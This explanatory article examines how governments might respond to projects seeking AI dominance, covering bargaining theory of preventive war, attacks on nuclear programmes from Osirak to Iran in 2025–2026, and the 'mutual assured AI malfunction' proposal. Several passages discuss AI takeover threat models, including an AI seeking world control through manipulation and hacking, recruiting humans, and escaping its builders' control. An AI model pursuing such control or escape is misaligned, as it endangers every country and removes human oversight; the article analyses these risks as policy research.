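# How states respond to bids for AI dominance

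## What a bid for AI dominance is and why states would resist it

A bid for AI dominance is a public or private project that aims to use artificial intelligence (AI) to gain a lead so large that no rival could afterwards resist the project's owner. A project also counts as a bid if other governments merely believe it has this aim, since they will act on that belief. Most discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is vastly better than humans at nearly all of them. Whoever built either one first might gain new weapons, much faster economic growth and a way to disarm opponents. That prospect threatens foreign states and, when the builder is a company, its own government.

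A government that wants to stop such a project can take over the company, cut it off from chips and money, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. Governments have hardly ever had to choose among these options in response to a real bid, so analysis of the choice relies on theory, older weapons programmes and recent disputes that only partly resemble a bid.

### Decisive strategic advantage

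In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead in technology and other resources a "decisive strategic advantage" if it would let its holder dominate the entire world. Bostrom mainly had in mind an AI acting on its own, but the term can also apply to a state or company that controls an AI and can use it to impose its will on every rival. The ability to threaten others with destruction is not enough, since several states already have it without dominating them. Domination may require safety from every existing and future attack, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*.

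AI could produce such a lead by speeding up its own development. A system able to do the work of AI researchers could help design a better system, which would do the work faster still, so a head start of some months might widen instead of closing. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises the skills he listed as mattering most to an AI seeking control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system with the first skill could use it to develop any of the others it lacked. For a state, the military value lies mostly in hacking and in technology research, which could yield new weapons and better surveillance.

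New weapons alone would probably not be enough to dominate a nuclear power. Nuclear deterrence works because some of the victim's warheads would survive a first strike and destroy the attacker's cities. An AI that could track submarines and mobile launchers, break into command systems or guide interceptors to most incoming missiles would weaken that threat. Without such a capability, it is hard to see how a lead in AI would be decisive against China, Russia or the United States, since they could still retaliate and would not have to obey.

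People disagree about whether any of this could happen. *Superintelligence 8* also quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), an earlier instalment of the reading group, one reader cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas as a precedent, in which a few hundred men with better technology overthrew empires of millions. Others replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasts of AI progress, answered that an AI could recruit discontented humans too.

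The readers also argued over the American atomic monopoly after 1945. One thought the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might only have led it to send troops across the rest of Europe. The United States did not try to dominate the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts Bostrom's view that an AI would not be restrained by much of what restrains people in that position, such as reluctance to risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it.

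Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered rough numbers in the same discussion. A thousandfold gain in productivity would still leave a team with a billion-dollar budget smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold gain would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He expected that others would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets long before it could get away with stealing theirs. But if AI research suddenly became the resource that mattered, he thought a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. Christiano was reasoning from orders of magnitude in 2014, with no data on how fast AI would improve, but he identified the central question, which is whether the gain is gradual enough for rivals to copy, bargain or confiscate.

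Much AI policy thinking assumes that a decisive advantage is possible, as the blogger pimpale observes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, which sets out to test that assumption one pathway at a time. A worried government may act before the question is settled if it thinks such an advantage is likely enough, and the consequences of being wrong serious enough, that waiting looks worse than acting.

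### Plans that others may read as a bid

Some plans that outsiders could see as a bid for dominance come from people whose stated aim is safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the control of advanced AI, introduced the idea of a "pivotal act". This is a single action, taken by whoever has advanced AI first, that permanently ends the danger from other AI projects. One example people discuss is melting every factory that makes AI chips.

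Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, described the usual argument that the first group to build AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. Its premises are that AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders take great care, and that even if the first group builds it safely, some other project will probably build an unsafe one later. Critch accepted these premises but rejected the conclusion. He argued that a company approaching AGI would already have startling capabilities to show influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology, so the company would not have to prevent unsafe AGI alone and by force.

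Critch also argued that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. Staff change jobs and talk, so competitors learn that another company is prepared to break into their systems or wreck their machines. They fear for their own safety and conclude that the race will have a single winner, and both reactions push them to hurry and take more risks. The team with the plan feels similar pressure, because it has to move before others shut it down or learn to defend themselves.

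This argument is about incentives, and Critch gave no example of events unfolding this way. In Critch's experience, the leading AI companies did not hold the view at all. The mechanism should work at least as strongly between states, because they have intelligence services to discover such plans and armed forces to respond to them. Critch wanted humanity to have hardware-destroying tools for emergencies, including an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely, and objected only to AGI developers planning to build them. That nation might still feel threatened by the tools even if someone else built them.

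One reader replied that believers in pivotal acts commit no fallacy, but have given up on persuading governments or the United Nations and don't consider "humanity should do X" a plan. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed spreading the change over many acts by many institutions, which would require more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" strategy in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing the supply chain, building quickly and denying chips to adversaries. The coalition would turn its lead into military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that join its side. The physicist Max Tegmark, a fierce critic of the strategy, reported in *The AGI Entente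 Delusion* that others in the same circles privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". He argued that it damages American security regardless of its ethics.

The Chinese or Russian government would have good reason to see the entente as a bid for dominance even if it believed everything Amodei says about his motives. The coalition would be asking it to accept military inferiority now in exchange for benefits later, when nothing could compel the coalition to provide them. Amodei has since asked democracies to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, in a January 2026 essay reported by the news site The Decoder. But the democracies would have to enforce that limit on themselves, and an adversary would have to trust them to do it.

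### Who makes the bid, and what a government can do about it

What a government can do depends largely on whether its own law reaches the project.

| Who makes the bid | Available responses | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| A company at home | Takeover, from close state direction to outright ownership | Courts, political opposition, the need to keep the company's engineers |
| A company abroad | Sanctions and export controls, sabotage, in the extreme case strikes | The protection of the host state |
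| A rival state | Sanctions and export controls, sabotage, strikes | Retaliation, possibly nuclear |

A government can compel a company at home without violence, but abroad it has only economic pressure and force. A strike on a foreign company's data centre is also an attack on the country that hosts it. Covert sabotage avoids some of the danger of an open attack, which is one reason a 2025 proposal for "mutual assured AI malfunction" relies on it heavily.

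A government's response to one bid can also look to other states like the start of another. A government that takes over its leading AI company removes a challenge to its own authority, but foreign governments then face a state project instead of a commercial one, which some may find more alarming.

### Preventive action, preemptive action and the commitment problem

A state acts preemptively when it uses force against an attack it believes is imminent, and preventively when it uses force or sabotage against a threat that may arise later. Writers on AI often blur the two. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for example, warns of "pre-emptive" war in the run-up to superintelligence, though its main argument concerns what a state could do with its strength afterwards. Nearly every attack on an AI project that people have imagined would be preventive, because a data centre training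 a model poses no imminent threat of attack.

The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) helps explain why a state would fight over future strength when it could negotiate. Fearon reasoned that because war destroys things both sides value, there must be some settlement that each would prefer to fighting. He found two convincing reasons why rational governments might still miss it. One is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and incentives to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good bargain, but one would later have an incentive to break it and no higher authority could stop that side from doing so.

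Fearon illustrated preemptive war with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Between states, peace becomes impossible to sustain when the gain from striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. If a state would win with probability 0.8 by attacking first and 0.3 by being attacked first, the gain is 0.5, so combined costs of 0.4 would be too low to deter both sides. Fearon doubted that many wars begin so simply. He did not find European leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they greatly overrated the advantage of attack.

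Fearon thought preventive motives were more common. In his account, a declining state may attack even if it never expects its rival to attack, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival has grown stronger. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to avoid a war by promising restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worthless because everyone could see that a stronger Russia would push harder there. Fearon claimed only that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war alone.

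Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that preventive and preemptive war share a mechanism. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would together gain by keeping the peace. In preemptive war, the shift happens because a state that declines to strike first gives its opponent the chance to do so. The shift has to be fast as well as large, because a slow one gives the rising state time to compensate its rival gradually.

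### A worked example

In a version with two periods, two states, one of them declining, dispute a prize worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 and a war later with probability p2, and fighting either war would reduce its payoff by c. If it fights now, the winner holds the prize for both periods, so the declining state's expected payoff is 2·p1 − c.

Suppose it waits instead. The most that the rising state can offer in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rising state has no reason to concede more than its rival could gain by fighting at that point, which is p2 − c, or nothing if that figure is negative. The declining state therefore fights now if

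2·p1 − c > 1 + max(0, p2 − c).

| p1 | p2 | c | Value of fighting now | Best value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Peace |

In the top row, the declining state expects to be almost helpless later, and it attacks. Raising the cost of war to 0.5 prevents the attack, even though the state expects to be just as weak later. In the bottom row, the cost of war is low again, but power hardly shifts, so the declining state can wait.

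If the war in the top row also costs the rising state 0.2, fighting gives the declining state 1.2 and the rising state 0.4. Both would do better by dividing the prize 0.7 to 0.3 in each period, which would give them 1.4 and 0.6. But in the second period the rising state can take everything, because its rival would only lose more by fighting. The declining state foresees this, so it values the deal at the 0.7 it is sure to get in the first period. That is less than the 1.2 it gets from fighting, so it goes to war.

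Even a state that expects to get nothing later fights only if p1 exceeds (1 + c)/2. Its chance of success must be above 60 per cent when c is 0.2, and above 75 per cent when c is 0.5. Methods with a lower c, such as sabotage, lower that threshold if they work. A longer future also lowers it. If a third period is added to the middle row, fighting now brings 1.6 while waiting still brings 1, so the state fights where it previously kept the peace. A two-period model is a poor representation of dominance that might last for generations.

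Powell's version has infinitely many periods, and war permanently destroys a fraction of what the states are fighting over. If that fraction is a tenth, a patient state will attack when its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than about 11 percentage points. If the fraction is a half or more, no shift in power is large enough to justify an attack. A state that expects nuclear retaliation may well be in that position, however much it fears a rival's AI.

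The two-period model's biggest omission is uncertainty about the rival's progress. Both states know p2 exactly, whereas a real government would have to guess whether a foreign project was about to succeed. Suppose that the project's success would leave the government with the 0.05 of the top row and its failure with the 0.6 of the bottom row, at a cost of war of 0.2. Waiting is then worth 1 plus 0.4 times the probability of failure, and fighting is worth 1.2, so the government attacks if it thinks success more likely than not. If its intelligence estimate of the chance of success rose from 45 to 55 per cent, that could be enough to make it attack. It would also have good reason to discount what the rising state told it, because the rising state would benefit from playing down its progress.

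Better information would not always prevent war. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, then chose war as it became confident that it would never be willing to satisfy them. A government that confirmed its worst suspicions about a rival's AI project might also choose war.

The model also assumes that war removes the commitment problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account never explains how. The objection is serious for AI, because an attack that destroyed data centres but left the engineers and their knowledge intact might only postpone the shift in power. The attacker would then face the same choice again, with a more hostile opponent.

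The model also doesn't show how often its conditions arise. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) says that large and rapid shifts in power through economic growth are exceedingly rare. If AI raises national power at the pace of earlier technologies, governments will have time to adjust and little reason to attack. The danger of preventive war depends on the same sudden jump that Christiano thought necessary for a decisive advantage.

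Finally, a real rising state has more options than the one in the example. Fearon noted that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its strength, as great powers once did when they let their rivals make compensating territorial gains. A country ahead in AI could share its models or cap its compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI), but its rivals would need a way to check that it had done so.

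## Attacks on nuclear programmes as the closest precedent

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from achieving dominance. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear weapons programmes. Several governments have thought such a programme dangerous enough to sabotage or bomb before it produced a weapon. These attacks are uncommon. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts a little over a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that had started for other reasons.

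Governments have planned more attacks on nuclear programmes than they have carried out. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant, and Washington declined. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but her government called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the US defence secretary, William Perry, was ready to risk a war to stop North Korea's programme, but a diplomatic agreement temporarily ended the crisis.

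### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years only the United States had atomic bombs, and some people in the West wanted it to use that lead while it lasted. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, proposed that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected the Soviet government to give way, but in a 1959 BBC interview he conceded that anyone who makes such a threat must be prepared to have the bluff called.

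President Truman never adopted the idea. Many Americans found it repugnant, and it might not have worked. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. A committee of American officers concluded in May 1949 that even a successful atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

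The United States also tried to bargain. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, inspect all countries and punish violators without any veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishment, and the talks were deadlocked by the end of the year. This was the commitment problem again, since whichever side moved first would have had to trust the other to follow.

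The Soviet Union meanwhile built its own bomb, with help from spies inside the American project, and tested it in August 1949. Three weeks later, CIA analysts, unaware of the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet test. If the American government had planned to wait until the last safe moment to strike, it would have acted years too late.

The American nuclear monopoly is the nearest any state has come to a decisive strategic advantage, but the United States had too few bombs for its lead to be decisive. American restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it could disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. The Soviet response may be a better guide. The Soviet Union was far behind, so it stole what nuclear secrets it could and hurried to catch up.

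### Washington and the Chinese bomb, 1963–1964

In the early 1960s, President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary operations against China's nuclear programme, and discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute that publishes declassified US records. Fuhrmann adds that the options included Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, raised the possibility of an "accidental drop" on Chinese facilities, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

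Kennedy wanted the Soviet Union to help, or at least not to object. The history magazine Origins describes a 1963 plan to ask the Soviet ambassador whether Moscow would tolerate American bombers destroying China's nuclear installations. When Averell Harriman went to Moscow that July to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, he also had instructions to sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese. Khrushchev showed no interest. Historians still disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

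The case against attacking came partly from the State Department, whose analysts concluded in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would mostly serve to deter attacks on China's own territory. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), they expected the United States to keep an overwhelming nuclear advantage even if China built intercontinental missiles, and they predicted that China would keep up the same border probes and support for revolutionaries. They recommended no change of policy. Secretary of State Dean Rusk liked the study, and the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson credit it with an immediate effect.

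In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked, unilateral American attack on China's nuclear facilities. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a raid on the suspected plutonium reactor would not have destroyed the source of the bomb's fuel.

The prevailing argument in Washington was that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much. A government that believed a rival was close to superintelligence could not reassure itself that way. The Chinese case is therefore good evidence that states will tolerate a hostile power's bomb when they expect to remain stronger, but weaker evidence that they would tolerate a bid for AI dominance.

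### Osirak and al-Kibar

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's leaders did not think they could tolerate an Iraqi nuclear bomb. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the attack Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost. Iranian jets had bombed the reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but had done little damage.

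The raid on Osirak probably did not make Iraq less likely to get a bomb. The reactor was under international safeguards, which would have made it difficult to use for weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without committing itself, and that the attack led it to pursue weapons in secret and with far more determination. Iraq turned from reactors to uranium enrichment, which it could spread over several sites and hide. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the programme grew from 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000 and from $400 million to $10 billion. His figures may be unreliable, because he later made claims about Iraqi weapons that turned out to be false.

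Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq lost its route to plutonium and still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran, which gave Saddam a reason to want nuclear weapons whatever Israel did. But the secrecy that followed the raid protected some of Iraq's nuclear sites from American bombing in 1991, because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were.

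Israel's raid on a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007 went better. Syria bulldozed the ruins and few governments complained. George W. Bush had earlier refused Israel's request that the United States bomb the reactor. He thought the mission would be easy but feared the political reaction to an attack without warning. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility, and neither was close to a weapon. Fuhrmann thinks this made their programmes much easier to delay.

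### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted making it. The software took over the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges and changed the speed of the rotors while showing the operators normal readings. Iranian engineers therefore saw centrifuges fail without knowing why.

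The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by the former UN inspector David Albright, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Officials in the Obama administration told the *New York Times* that the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Others doubted this because Iran replaced the machines within months and its output of enriched uranium rose during 2010. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the attack may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that it could repair.

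The highest estimate of the delay Stuxnet caused comes from people with a reason to present the operation as a success, and the output figures fit better with a delay of months. Stuxnet killed nobody and did not start a war, so even a short delay may have been worthwhile. But it depended on surprise, and the same method would have been much harder to use again once Iran knew what to look for.

### Iran since June 2025

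Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Together, the two countries' attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. American officials claimed the attacks had set the programme back about two years, while a leaked assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months.

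US intelligence agencies later reached an estimate in between. They judged that Iran could have built a bomb within about three to six months before the strikes, and within about nine months to a year afterwards, so the strikes delayed a possible bomb by roughly half a year. Reuters reported these figures in May 2026, in an article Ynet published as *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran again on 28 February, and two months of fighting had not changed the estimate. American forces had concentrated on conventional targets, and analysts thought few major nuclear targets remained that bombs could readily and safely destroy.

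The main obstacle was the uranium Iran had already enriched. Iran had about 440 kilograms at 60 per cent purity, which is a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said in The Korea Herald's *Grossi: Iran's uranium likely still at Isfahan* that most of it was probably still at Isfahan. Iran keeps most of it in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). US agencies reportedly believe that Iranian staff can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

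Some Israeli estimates of the delay are much longer. *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) puts it at three to five years. In Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan*, Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's atomic energy commission for over four decades, doubted that the damage would gain more than another two or three years. The Jewish Chronicle's *Iran 'building 50 missiles a month' in push to replenish arsenal* reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, claimed in November 2026 that over 80 per cent of Iran's nuclear industrial base was gone.

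These figures don't necessarily contradict the American intelligence estimate, which covers the time Iran would need to build a single bomb, for which it could use uranium it already has. The longer estimates seem to cover the programme as a whole. Israel also killed leading Iranian scientists, and Albright told Reuters that this made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. The real delay may therefore exceed half a year. Nobody outside Iran can measure it well, because the attacks ended most inspections.

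Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. An agreement that September set out how inspections could resume, but Iran declared it void in November, according to the text of an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published. Inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. As of November 2026, the agency did not know exactly where that plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

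In July 2026, US intelligence analysts judged that continued strikes would probably not soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). By mid-November, the United States was relying on sanctions and a blockade.

### When states attack, and how much it delays the target

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Fuhrmann and Kreps, is the main statistical study of these decisions. They collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, including attacks in wartime. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic and when the two had conflicting foreign policy interests.

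The estimated coefficient for earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. The coefficient does not translate directly into a probability of attack. Fox and colleagues got the same result in 2020 when they reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code. This confirms the calculation but does not test whether other reasonable choices of data or method would change the result.

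Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Individual cases seem to contradict this. Fuhrmann himself says that the expected military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that Indian officials worried about foreign condemnation when they considered attacking Kahuta. One possible explanation is that Fuhrmann and Kreps studied serious consideration of an attack as well as actual attacks. Fear of retaliation or condemnation may do little to stop leaders from considering an attack but much more to stop them from ordering it.

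*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks caused less delay, because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, which is when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

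A later study, *Unfair fights*, found that preventive conflict is most likely when a much stronger state confronts a weak but rising one, and that a rising state about to overtake its rival is not especially likely to provoke an attack. If that holds for AI, a close race between the United States and China would be less dangerous than discussions of power transitions usually suggest, and a small country with an ambitious AI programme would have more to fear.

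All this work draws on few events. Iraq and Iran account for many of the attacks, so a feature peculiar to those two countries could easily look like a general rule.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear programme depends on fissile material, which is scarce and difficult to make. Iran's programme was delayed by only half a year, largely because its stock of enriched uranium survived. The nearest equivalent in AI is a trained model, which is a computer file. Its owner can keep copies in several countries, so an attacker would be unlikely to destroy them all. Chips are more like centrifuges, since they are physical, expensive and slow to replace in large numbers. An attack on data centres might therefore prevent a rival from training its next model or running many copies of its present one, but the rival would still have the models it had already trained.

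Large data centres are easier to find than a centrifuge hall under a mountain, because they need a great deal of power and cooling, but it is much harder to tell what is happening inside them. Before June 2025, inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had and how enriched it was, and everyone agreed on what those numbers meant for a bomb. No inspectorate measures AI projects in that way, and there is no agreed threshold for when a model would give its owner a decisive advantage. A government would have to act on something closer to the CIA's 1949 guess about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Iraq's behaviour after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981 also suggests that a first attack would lead the target to disperse and hide its work.

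Civilian use has not protected nuclear facilities very well. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's Bushehr power plant while West German engineers were helping to build it. Data centres have many more civilian users. One that trains an advanced model may also run software for banks and hospitals, possibly in the attacker's own country. That makes an attack more harmful for everyone, but the precedents give little reason to think it would stop a sufficiently frightened government.

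The largest difference is the possibility of nuclear retaliation. The 16 attacks in *Attacking the Atom* targeted countries without nuclear weapons, whereas both leading AI powers have large arsenals. Some Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test, but neither attack took place. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, when Israel already had nuclear weapons, but missed. Iraq was already under heavy bombardment by a US-led coalition, so it had less to lose than a government choosing to attack in peacetime.

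Democracies have also been attacked less often than autocracies. Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democratic country, although several democracies considered building a bomb or built one. A Chinese attack on American data centres would therefore have almost no precedent, since the target would be democratic, nuclear-armed and at least as strong as the attacker. An American attack on Chinese data centres would fit the pattern somewhat better, because China is autocratic and the two countries fought each other in Korea. But the United States decided against attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964, when the choice was easier.

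The record is much less reassuring for countries that host computing capacity for others and have no nuclear weapons of their own. In 2026 Iran attacked data centres in Gulf countries in that position, though it was not trying to stop a bid for AI dominance.

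## Mutual assured AI malfunction: the 2025 proposal and its critics

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give the AI industry top priority for scarce supplies.

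In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a state's bid for AI dominance would provoke other states to sabotage it. They called the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, states do not bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to disable their projects before they succeed.

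### What could happen to an American project

The three authors drew the possible results of an American superintelligence project as a tree. It branches on whether rivals disable the project, whether it outpaces China, whether its builders keep control of AI systems that are designing their successors, and whether those systems produce superintelligence or a decisive weapon. If a rival disables the project, the United States has wasted its money and faces a confrontation. If the project outpaces China and its builders lose control, the worst result is that everyone dies.

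On another path, the US project outpaces China, avoids sabotage and stays under its builders' control, but produces neither superintelligence nor a new weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing still treats the attempt as a grave escalation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang regard extreme escalation as the typical outcome of such a project. The tree shows how such escalation could happen, but gives little indication of how likely each path is.

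### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts with a state that alone has AI systems better than any human scientist or engineer. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the proposal's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasize the speed of invention more than any one weapon. The leader might produce better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than its rivals could respond, until it could attack even a nuclear power without fear of retaliation. It could promise restraint, but the commitment problem would arise again, since Russia, in their example, would not find an American promise reassuring.

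The leader's rivals can decide that the project endangers them without knowing whether the leader will keep control of its AI, because they would be no safer if it lost control. A superintelligence that escaped its builders could harm every country, so even allies would have reason to object to the project.

Rivals also have the means to interfere. Developing the best models takes hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that their owners could not easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. A project could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would cost money and slow it down. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that frightened rivals will threaten to disable the project, and that a leader who expects this will hold back.

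The conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps alone. They explain why a rival might attack, but a leader who foresaw an attack could also protect its data centres, threaten to retaliate or try to finish sooner.

MAIM is partly a prediction that states can already cripple one another's AI projects and will do so if they feel threatened enough. It is also a recommendation that governments keep their projects vulnerable on purpose, even as technology makes them easier to hide or protect. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper blurred the two, and a defender of the proposal conceded in the comments that it could have been clearer.

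Someone can accept the prediction and reject the recommendation, or the reverse. An American official who expects Chinese sabotage might conclude that the United States should harden its data centres as quickly as possible. Someone else might doubt that the threat of sabotage will arise by itself, but want governments to create it because they think the alternative is an uncontrolled race.

### The escalation ladder

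Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from the mildest hostile measures to the most severe. A state can start with a mild measure and move to harsher ones if its rival does not back down.

| Rung | What the threatened state does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out how far the project has got | Spies can also steal the technology |
| Covert sabotage | Disrupts the project without admitting it | The victim may take it for an accident |
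| Overt cyberattack | Openly disables the project's computers | The victim may retaliate by other means |
| Kinetic attack | Destroys data centres or the infrastructure they need | It is an attack on another country's territory |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | It may lead to general war |

The upper rungs of the escalation ladder are further apart for China than the table suggests. Delaney observes in a later assessment, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear in flight. A conventional missile strike on an American data centre could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war. China could escalate gradually from espionage to open cyberattacks, but the next step after that might be a much larger escalation.

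"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes several measures to make the escalation ladder safer. Under the proposal, states would tell each other which projects they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and prepare cyberattacks that could stop a project without bombs. They would also allow inspections, so that a rival doesn't mistake a data centre running consumer services for one building a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections and technology that verifies where chips are.

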